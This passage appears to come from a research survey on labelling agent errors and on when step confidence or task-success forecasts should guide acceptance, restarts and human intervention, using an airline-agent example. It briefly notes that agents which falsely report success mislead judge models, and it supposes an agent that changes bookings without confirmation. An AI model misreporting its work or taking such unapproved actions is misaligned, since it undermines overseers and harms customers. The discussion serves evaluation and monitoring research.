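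*MAADBench* (2026) compares the costs of benchmarks that locate errors inside runs. Who&When, which marks the decisive error in failed runs, took 84.3 person-hours to annotate 184 runs, about 27 minutes each. A 2025 dataset by Deshpande and colleagues took about 115 person-minutes per run, because four more people checked the first annotator's work. At these rates, locating the errors in the airline's 200 runs would take 92 to 383 hours and cost about $1,800 to $7,700 at the $20 an hour that *MAADBench* assumes.

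Annotators can still disagree after those hours of work. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the root cause of failure in long runs. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart.

Annotators agree more on narrower questions. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 2,264 actions by computer-use agents was aligned with the user's task. Their agreement was 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty space, so only about four labelled actions remained in each of the 558 runs.

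People can also correct a model's draft instead of labelling from scratch. Zhao and colleagues had more than 63,000 steps to annotate and considered human labour alone too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each failed run in full and set the final labels. Their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, though starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement.

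### Model judges

A model can also do all the judging, at a small fraction of the price. Claude Opus 4.8 judged all of OSReward for about $100, and GPT-5.5 did so for $45. Opus matched the human verdict on 89.7% of runs, but on only 69.7% of the 284 hardest. Overall, the 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, while varying which screenshots they saw changed it by less than half a point. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore mislead its judge. A majority vote among the top three judges improved on the best one by only about a point, because judges tend to fail on the same runs.

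Two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) found that two models gave the same labels 91% of the time, but some of those shared labels could still be wrong. The AgentProcessBench results also showed that judges are worse at locating the first error than at labeling steps one by one.

A judge model's choice of step also depends on how much of the run it is shown. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a judge model choose the step most responsible for the result of a coding agent's run. When the judge was shown what happened after each step it was scoring, its choice moved later in 59 of 70 runs. The average shift was 54% of the run's length. Two other judge models showed a similar shift on a smaller set of runs.

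The researchers treat the shift as bias because the judge uses an action's consequences to estimate its contribution. The experiment doesn't show which choice was right, since later steps can also expose a real mistake. But the shift makes two sets of step labels hard to compare unless both judges saw the same part of the run.

### Planners and reference solutions

A planning program can label steps exactly if it has a formal description of the environment. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses such a program to list all the shortest plans from the current state and collect the first action of each. Any action in that set is optimal, so the method works well even when several actions are equally good, and it needs no annotator.

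When such labels are wrong, they are usually too strict. A harmless extra action, such as looking up a reservation twice, is labeled incorrect because it isn't part of any shortest plan. The planner also needs the conditions and effects of every action written in a formal language, which is feasible for puzzles and simulated households but not for the actions of an airline's customers.

A recorded solution is easier to obtain than a planner, but comparing actions against it may mark valid alternatives as wrong. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model propose an action at one step of a correct solution and provisionally marked it wrong if it differed from the recorded action. Three models then voted on whether the recorded action was strictly better. The researchers kept cases with three yes votes, dropped those with three no votes, and had people check some of the rest.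 In a sample of 100 verified cases, 96 labels matched human judgement. Agreement would probably be lower across all the steps of an ordinary run, because the vote removes many of the doubtful cases.

### Continuations from each step

In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. Math-Shepherd then labeled steps without human annotators. A model finishes each partial solution several times, and the step's label depends on whether the final answers are right.

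A common way to label a step is to count it as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors in labels based on continuations. A wrong step is labeled correct if the model later repairs the mistake, and a correct step is labeled wrong if the model later fails.

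Suppose the model recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time. At least one of eight continuations will then succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), so the wrong step will almost always count as correct. Now suppose the work left after a correct step is so difficult that the model completes it only 10% of the time. All eight continuations will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the correct step will then count as wrong. Using 32 continuations would reduce the second error to about 3% but make the first almost certain.

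Xie and colleagues compared step labels derived from model continuations with the human labels in PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across the seven models that wrote the continuations. Larger models didn't reliably produce more accurate labels, as a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a maths model with 1.5 billion.

The researchers then had another model read each successful continuation and stop counting it as a success if it explicitly revised the step being judged. This raised accuracy to between 66.7% and 71.0%. The correction doesn't help with correct steps that the model fails to build on, because a later failure is no evidence about whether the earlier step was correct.

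These errors occur because a continuation label estimates the chance of final success, which is what a task forecast predicts. The correct reservation lookup in the flight change had a rollout value of 0.6, so an agent that stated a step confidence of 0.95 there would look overconfident by 0.35. Extra continuations would only measure the 0.6 more precisely. The airline's 48,000 partial runs would therefore give a less noisy estimate of the chance of final success but would not measure step correctness.

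With agents, each continuation also has to start from the same state of the environment, which is difficult in practice. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that actions such as sending an email or deleting a file rule out repeated attempts. Even recorded coding runs can be hard to restore. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) could rebuild only 70 of 94 exactly, because some programs printed different values each time.

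A restored state can also look identical to the original but behave differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in an environment where tools failed at random 20% of the time. In 20 cases, the continuation differed from the original run because the snapshot didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all 24 cases whether or not the position was saved, but the fixed program they used retried failed tools, which an agent might not do.

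### Executed corrections and inserted errors

Researchers can also change one step and rerun the rest of the task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about which event caused a failure needs a test like this, because a judge reading the transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. One system they discuss, DoVer, edits a plan or message at a saved point and lets the agent resume. Another, CausalFlow, replaces a step and reruns what follows when possible, and otherwise only predicts the result.

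*MAADBench* gives the cost of a labeling procedure in which a model examines candidate steps one at a time until it finds the decisive error. Errors late in the run cost more to find because the model examines more steps first. Chance is the main source of wrong labels. If the agent would succeed in 30% of reruns without any correction, one success after correcting a step is weak evidence that the step was the decisive error. Researchers need reruns with the original step for comparison.

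The same idea works in reverse. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting a known error into each of many successful runs and keeping those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a labelled decisive step that nobody had to search for.

Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A model could find the faulty step there just by checking where the reasoning ends.

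### Scorers trained without step labels

Jia and colleagues train a step scorer using only the correctness of final answers. The scorer gives every partial solution a probability p of containing an error, and a weighted average of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the final answer is wrong. The weights are proportional to e^(p/α), so the highest probabilities count most. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, the weighted average is 0.87, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.37. When the researchers used the maximum instead, the scorer soon gave meaningful predictions only for the complete solution.

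The method treats every step in a solution as correct if the final answer is correct. Mavi and colleagues found 60 solutions on GSM8K that had a correct answer but a wrong step, and training on solutions like these would teach the scorer to accept errors.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a scorer to locate the first error in a solution without using step labels or final answers. For each possible position of the error, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. They then measure the probability a language model assigns to these signs, scoring several solutions together, and train the scorer to choose the positions that make the signs most probable. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a version trained on human labels. The scorer located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately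 than the same model used as a judge.

The scorer is trained on the model's own judgements, so it can learn errors that the model makes consistently. The joint scoring also sometimes favoured the same error position in every solution, which the researchers had to correct.

Oh, Li and colleagues propose a label-free score that compares the probability a model gives an action before and after reinforcement learning. If training raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log(0.6/0.2), about 1.1. If the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the score is about −1.1. They prove that when training has reached its optimum, the score is proportional to the action's advantage, which is how much more reward it should bring than the average action.

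This method requires word probabilities from both versions of the model. If the versions differ too much, the score mostly reflects general changes in style, and if they differ too little, it carries hardly any signal. The score also measures progress towards reward, so a developer would have to convert it into a probability and check it against step labels before using it as a step confidence.

### How well the decisive error can be located

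Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, compared ways of finding the decisive error on Who&When and two newer benchmarks. Their own method looks for steps with unusual internal activations. Later steps often look more suspicious than the error that caused them, so the method passes some of that suspicion back to the earlier steps they drew on. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named exactly the labelled step:

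| Runs | GPT-4o, single prompt | GPT-4o, ErrorProbe | Activation method, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 14.8 | 38.6 | 47.6 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 6.9 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| CORRECT-Error | 28.4 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 16.3 | 27.1 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 |

ErrorProbe, which has a model diagnose the failure and then verify the diagnosis, did much better than a single prompt. The activation method did best on four of the five sets, though some test sets are tiny. The hand-crafted part of Who&When, for example, has only 58 runs, half of which were used for testing. The activation method also needs some step labels, because the researchers used the labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

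Judges newer than GPT-4o also have trouble. Shen and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 software tasks eight times each. They chose 47 failed runs from tasks the agent had solved two to six times, then restarted the agent from points throughout each run, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They defined the decisive step as the one where the chance of success fell most.

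GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 each searched every run for the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. 26 answers reported no mistake, and for 66% of the other 162, the measured chance of success didn't fall at the chosen step. A human annotator labelled 30 of the runs, and the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten labelled steps that the researchers could check.

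These figures may understate how often the judges were right about mistakes. The measurements are noisy because the researchers used as few as 16 continuations before and after a step. With 16, if the true chance of success fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the measured chance would stay the same or rise about a third of the time.

More importantly, a fall in the chance of success shows only that an action was worse than what the agent usually does. If the airline's agent always changes bookings without asking, its chance of success is already zero before it does so, and the unconfirmed change causes no fall. A judge who reports that change is still right that it was a mistake. The two GPT-6 judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues count this against them, but successful runs often contain errors that the agent repaired.

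### Too few continuations to blame a step

He et al. tried to measure the effect of individual steps in a coding agent's search for the files relevant to a software problem. They ran 1,901 continuations on 38 tasks, eight from each starting point, in 12.7 hours. Of the 190 step effects they estimated, 5.3% were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests, about what chance alone would produce, and none were significant after correction.

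How much the continuations varied depended mainly on the task. After He et al. adjusted for the average result, the task explained 64% of the remaining differences in variability, compared with 20% when they shuffled the data. The step's position explained little, and the type of tool had no detectable effect. They conclude that uncertainty about how a run will turn out depends mostly on the task, so running more continuations probably wouldn't be enough to isolate the effects of steps. They studied only file search, and code editing may be different.

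The experiment could have missed moderate step effects. When the chance of success is near 50%, eight continuations on each side of a step can reliably detect only a fall of about 50 percentage points. Detecting a fall of 10 points takes about 200 on each side, which would mean about 1.2 million partial runs for the airline's 6,000 steps.

Shen and colleagues got further by concentrating their continuations where the chance of success seemed to fall. In all 47 runs, they found a point after which they could be reasonably confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. However, they confirmed both sides of the largest fall with at least 32 continuations in only 13 of those runs. Their method also depends on tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, but the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at 77 of the 150 tasks and failed all eight at another 28.

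## Which target suits which decision

Step labels are worth collecting only if a decision depends on whether individual steps are correct. Many decisions about an agent depend instead on whether it completes the task, and some depend on a quantity that neither step labels nor task-success labels measure.

### Accepting a finished result

When the airline's agent reports that it has changed a flight, the airline can accept the result or have someone check it. To decide, the airline needs the probability that the task succeeded given the whole run, which is the task forecast at the last step. Confidence that the last step is correct would be misleading, because a final message can accurately report a change that the agent should not have made.

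The costs determine how high the forecast must be to accept a result without checking it. Suppose a check costs 2 and accepting a failed change costs 20. If the check always catches a failure, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 2/20, so the airline should check any result with a forecast below 0.9. Lin and colleagues point out that this comparison should also account for the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer who catches only half the failures saves 10 per failure on average instead of 20, so the check is worthwhile only when the forecast is below 0.8.

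Step-level confidence is needed when someone will rely on the agent's working as well as its answer. A teacher who wants to show a class the agent's solution needs to know that every step is right, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that.

### Abandoning or restarting a run

Abandoning a run avoids the remaining steps but gives up the chance of success, so this decision needs the current forecast of task success. Step confidence is a poor basis for it. An agent may recover from a wrong step, as the agents that Duan and colleagues studied did for about half their errors, and it can also take sensible steps in a run that can no longer succeed.

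Deciding whether to restart also requires a forecast for a fresh attempt at the same task. If the current run has a 0.3 chance of success and a fresh attempt would have a 0.7 chance, restarting raises the chance of success by 0.4. If the task is so hard that a fresh attempt would also have a 0.3 chance, restarting doesn't help. A forecast based only on task difficulty isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

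Hathidara's trained agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail, so their forecasts are better suited to deciding which tasks to give an agent than to deciding when to restart it. Hathidara measures the first use directly, as the agent's success rate on the half of the tasks where its early confidence is highest.

Any stopping rule will sometimes end a run that would have succeeded. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor on complete runs, then applies it to runs still in progress. It proves limits on the probability of a false alarm and on the probability of missing a run that needs intervention. Neither limit shows whether stopping or restarting a run improves the result.

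### Asking before an irreversible action

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a cancelled flight and a seat on another one. The agent is about to send the refund, which it can't reverse, and the probability that the refund is right is 0.95. A correct refund gains 1 and a wrong one loses 50, so the expected value of sending it is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55.

Suppose a correct refund is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −50, and doing nothing is worth 0. Sending the refund without asking is then better than doing nothing only if the probability that the refund is correct exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and always reveals the right action, the agent should skip the question only if that probability exceeds 99.8%. Otherwise it should ask first, even if its forecast of task success is 0.9.

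The task forecast is the wrong number for this calculation, and using it can make the agent too cautious or too willing to act. Suppose the refund is 99.9% certain to be right, but the forecast is only 0.6 because seats on other flights are scarce. Sending the refund is worth 0.999 − 0.05 = 0.949, but the agent would calculate 0.6 − 20 = −19.4 from the forecast and ask when it had little reason to. Now suppose the grader checks only the new booking, so the forecast is 0.99 even though the refund has a 5% chance of going to the wrong account. The agent would calculate 0.99 − 0.5 = +0.49 and send a refund that is worth −1.55 on average.

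The step label must also account for the relevant harm. A label for whether the action is valid wouldn't work here, because the payment system will accept a refund to the wrong account. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor to judge each action before it runs, gives a related reason to use step labels, which is that an outcome label doesn't show which step called for intervention or which earlier evidence justified intervening.

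The threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, so it should differ between actions. *AgentTether* (2026) measures how far each action departs from the agent's current intent, and sets a stricter limit for destructive actions than for gathering information. Its score measures dissimilarity rather than probability, so a developer can't calculate the thresholds from costs as in the refund example.

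A threshold of 99.8% also requires more accuracy than most stated confidences have. In Theron's tests, Phi-4's average confidence in its first wrong steps was above this threshold. Where confidence is this unreliable, it is safer to bar the agent from whole classes of irreversible actions. Lin and colleagues describe this approach as complementary to judging each action.

### Choosing where a reviewer should look

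A reviewer who has time to inspect three steps out of 30 needs the probability that each step is wrong. The forecast of task success can help her choose which run to open, but not where to look inside it. A sudden fall in the forecast may point to a mistake, but it may also have another cause, such as a sold-out flight.

Mavi and colleagues flag a whole response if the score for any step crosses a threshold, and that step shows the reviewer where to start. On a private set of questions about real clinical notes, a trained step scorer had an AUROC of 0.940 and could catch 90% of the incorrect responses while flagging 15.2% of the correct ones.

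The step most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to check. Suppose one step has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, but an error there would lower the chance of success by only 0.05. Another has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, but an error there would lower the chance of success by 0.65. The expected losses are 0.02 and 0.065, so a reviewer trying to save the task should check the second step first. A developer looking for common mistakes to fix might reasonably start with the first.

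### Choosing among several attempts

If an agent attempts the same task eight times, the user wants the attempt with the highest probability of success. End-task success is the right target here, but the forecast has to distinguish between attempts at the same task, and a high overall AUROC doesn't show that it can.

Fan and colleagues compared five judges in the GAIA test where step labels helped one judge choose among eight attempts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under each selection rule. The combined rule uses step labels to choose among the attempts the judge classifies as successful.

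| Judge | First attempt judged successful | Combined | Highest share of correct steps | Most correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 49.1 |

The combined rule beat the outcome verdict alone with all five judges, but the weakest judge did better with the share of correct steps alone. A simple majority vote among the eight answers got 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

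The differences are small in absolute terms. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of questions out of 53, which suggests that the largest gain over the first rule was eight questions and the smallest was one.

The comparison also favours the combined rule because the outcome verdict was only yes or no. When a judge approved several attempts, the first rule took the earliest, while the combined rule could choose among them. A graded forecast of task success would also have made that choice possible, but the experiment didn't test one.

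### The gain from stepping in

A developer who can help an agent partway through a run needs to know how much the help would change the result. Lin and colleagues call this the *intervention advantage*. For an intervention i after history h_t, it is

A_i(h_t) = E[U | do i, h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t],

where U is the value of the result. The first term is the expected value if the developer intervenes now, and the second is the expected value if the agent carries on alone. Intervening is worthwhile when the advantage exceeds its cost.

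Suppose two runs each have a 0.4 chance of success, and success is worth 1. In the first, the agent is searching for the wrong airport, and a short correction would raise its chance to 0.8. In the second, the right flight is almost full, and the same amount of help would raise the chance only to 0.45. If helping subtracts 0.1 from a run's expected value, the net gain is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the first run and 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 for the second, so only the first is worth helping.

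The task forecast is 0.4 in both runs, so it doesn't distinguish them. It gives the second term of the formula but not the first. Step confidence gives neither term, since a step can be wrong and easy to fix, wrong and impossible to fix, or right in a run that still needs help.

A forecast is enough in one special case, where a person could take over any run and complete it with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9 and handing over carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should hand over whenever its own forecast of success is below 0.8. This rule stops working once the agent has done something the person can't undo. Lin and colleagues note that handing over is therefore most valuable before an irreversible action, although waiting may give the agent more evidence about whether it needs help.

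### What happens when someone steps in

Accurate forecasts of failure can still lead to harmful interventions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure, using steps that were each labelled with the outcome of their run. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out steps. When it predicted a high probability of failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. On HotpotQA, this reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 53%, and left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70%.

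Their explanation uses three rates. If the agent fails a share p of tasks without help, and intervention rescues a share r of those but ruins a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervention raises the success rate only when p > d/(r + d), where p is the share of tasks the agent would fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that intervention fixes, and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of tasks. The pilot estimates of 12% for r and 56% for d put the threshold at 82%, so intervention was predicted to help. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding a warning instead of undoing the action raised success by 2.8 percentage points. The estimate of d is rough because the agent rarely succeeded in the pilot.

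Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to interruption, rather than how well the model predicts failure. Their results also raise doubts about the predictions. On HotpotQA with Qwen-3-8B, intervening at random steps at the same rate gave 49% success, versus 51% when the model chose the steps. The AUROC of 0.94 came from only 21 held-out tasks, so it may largely reflect which tasks were hard.

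In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefit of help directly. They gave an ALFWorld agent outdated or missing observations, then continued each run twice from the same state, once with an up-to-date observation and once without. They used these pairs to train three predictors, which estimated whether the agent had received a faulty observation, whether it would succeed without help and whether it would succeed with help. Their system refreshed the observation only if a fault and failure were both likely and the predicted benefit was large enough.

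One method combines a signal about a particular step with a forecast of task success and an estimate of the benefit of help. It raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% in 300 test runs, a gain of nine successes, and never intervened when the observation was correct. The test covered only one kind of inserted fault and one simple remedy, so other errors may be harder to handle.

Judging a mistake afterwards is also different from preventing it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) showed a supervisor model each irreversible action before an office agent carried it out, and let the supervisor replace one action per run. The study then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The difference in success rates is a direct estimate of intervention advantage, and the study subtracted 5 percentage points from it for the interruption.

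GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at correcting a failed run after seeing all of it, but the weakest of five at supervising runs live. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than it did afterwards. Live supervisors could intervene only before irreversible actions, which probably explains some of the drop, but the other four had the same restriction.

Predicting whether the agent will repair its own error avoids some unnecessary interruptions. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that agents left unrepaired, depending on the agent. They did not intervene on these errors, and help may also fail to fix an error that the agent won't repair.

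### Three positions on the right target

Hathidara prioritizes the outcome, as do Lin and colleagues. Hathidara has shown that training on outcomes can make an agent's confidence predict success better. But the outcome is all that matters only if the outcome label captures everything the user cares about, and the refund example shows how a label can fail to do so.

Lin and colleagues treat the calibration of task forecasts as the relevant target for deployment, and show that calibrated step confidences don't guarantee calibrated forecasts. They also argue that even a perfect forecast isn't enough to decide when to intervene. They assume that deployed agents can produce useful forecasts, but in their ALFWorld runs a simple step count did better than the agents' stated forecasts.

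Mavi and colleagues favour scoring each step to detect errors. Their evidence is strong for conversations, where step scoring helped every method they tried, and mixed for math problems. They chose tasks in which each step has an objectively correct answer, so their results provide little evidence about open-ended work, where annotators may disagree about which steps were mistakes.

Oh and colleagues argue that predicting task failure is too narrow a test of an agent's uncertainty. They want evaluations to also cover how many valid actions were available, how hard the task was and how much ambiguity came from outside the agent. This information could help an agent decide whether to ask the user, gather more evidence or return to an earlier state. For example, if a customer's request is ambiguous, asking the customer to clarify will help more than searching the database again.

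Their pilot showed that several existing signals predict task success poorly, but they have not tested the broader evaluation they propose. That evaluation depends on separating these sources of uncertainty, which they acknowledge is an open problem. Their definition of a good uncertainty estimate also still relies on the outcome, since it requires uncertainty to be lower on average in runs that earn a higher reward.

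Hathidara's position is the hardest of these to defend as a general rule, because whether to take an irreversible action depends on whether that action is right. Outcomes remain the better target for accepting results, abandoning runs and choosing among attempts, while step correctness is better for reviewing a run, if someone can define what counts as a correct step. The broader evaluation could become the most useful for choosing how to help, but so far the best evidence on that decision comes from experiments that compare runs with and without help.

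### Reporting both scores

A report that uses both targets should give the exact wording of the question put to the agent. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a poor score reflects bad judgement or a question that didn't match the target.

An evaluation that uses step labels should also state how the steps were labelled. Fan and colleagues repeated their selection test with judges that assessed each step independently, instead of counting later steps as wrong when they depended on an earlier mistake. The combined rule's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2. With the strongest judge, the drop was larger than the original gain from using step labels.

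Each target needs its own calibration and ranking figures. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap at different step numbers and how many runs reached each step. They prefer step numbers to fractions of a run because a live monitor can't compute those fractions. Margins of error should come from resampling whole runs rather than single forecasts.

Averaging the two targets into a single score can hide large errors in both. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's late signed gaps are −0.311 for steps and +0.420 for tasks. Their average is about +0.05, which would make the agent look almost perfectly calibrated.
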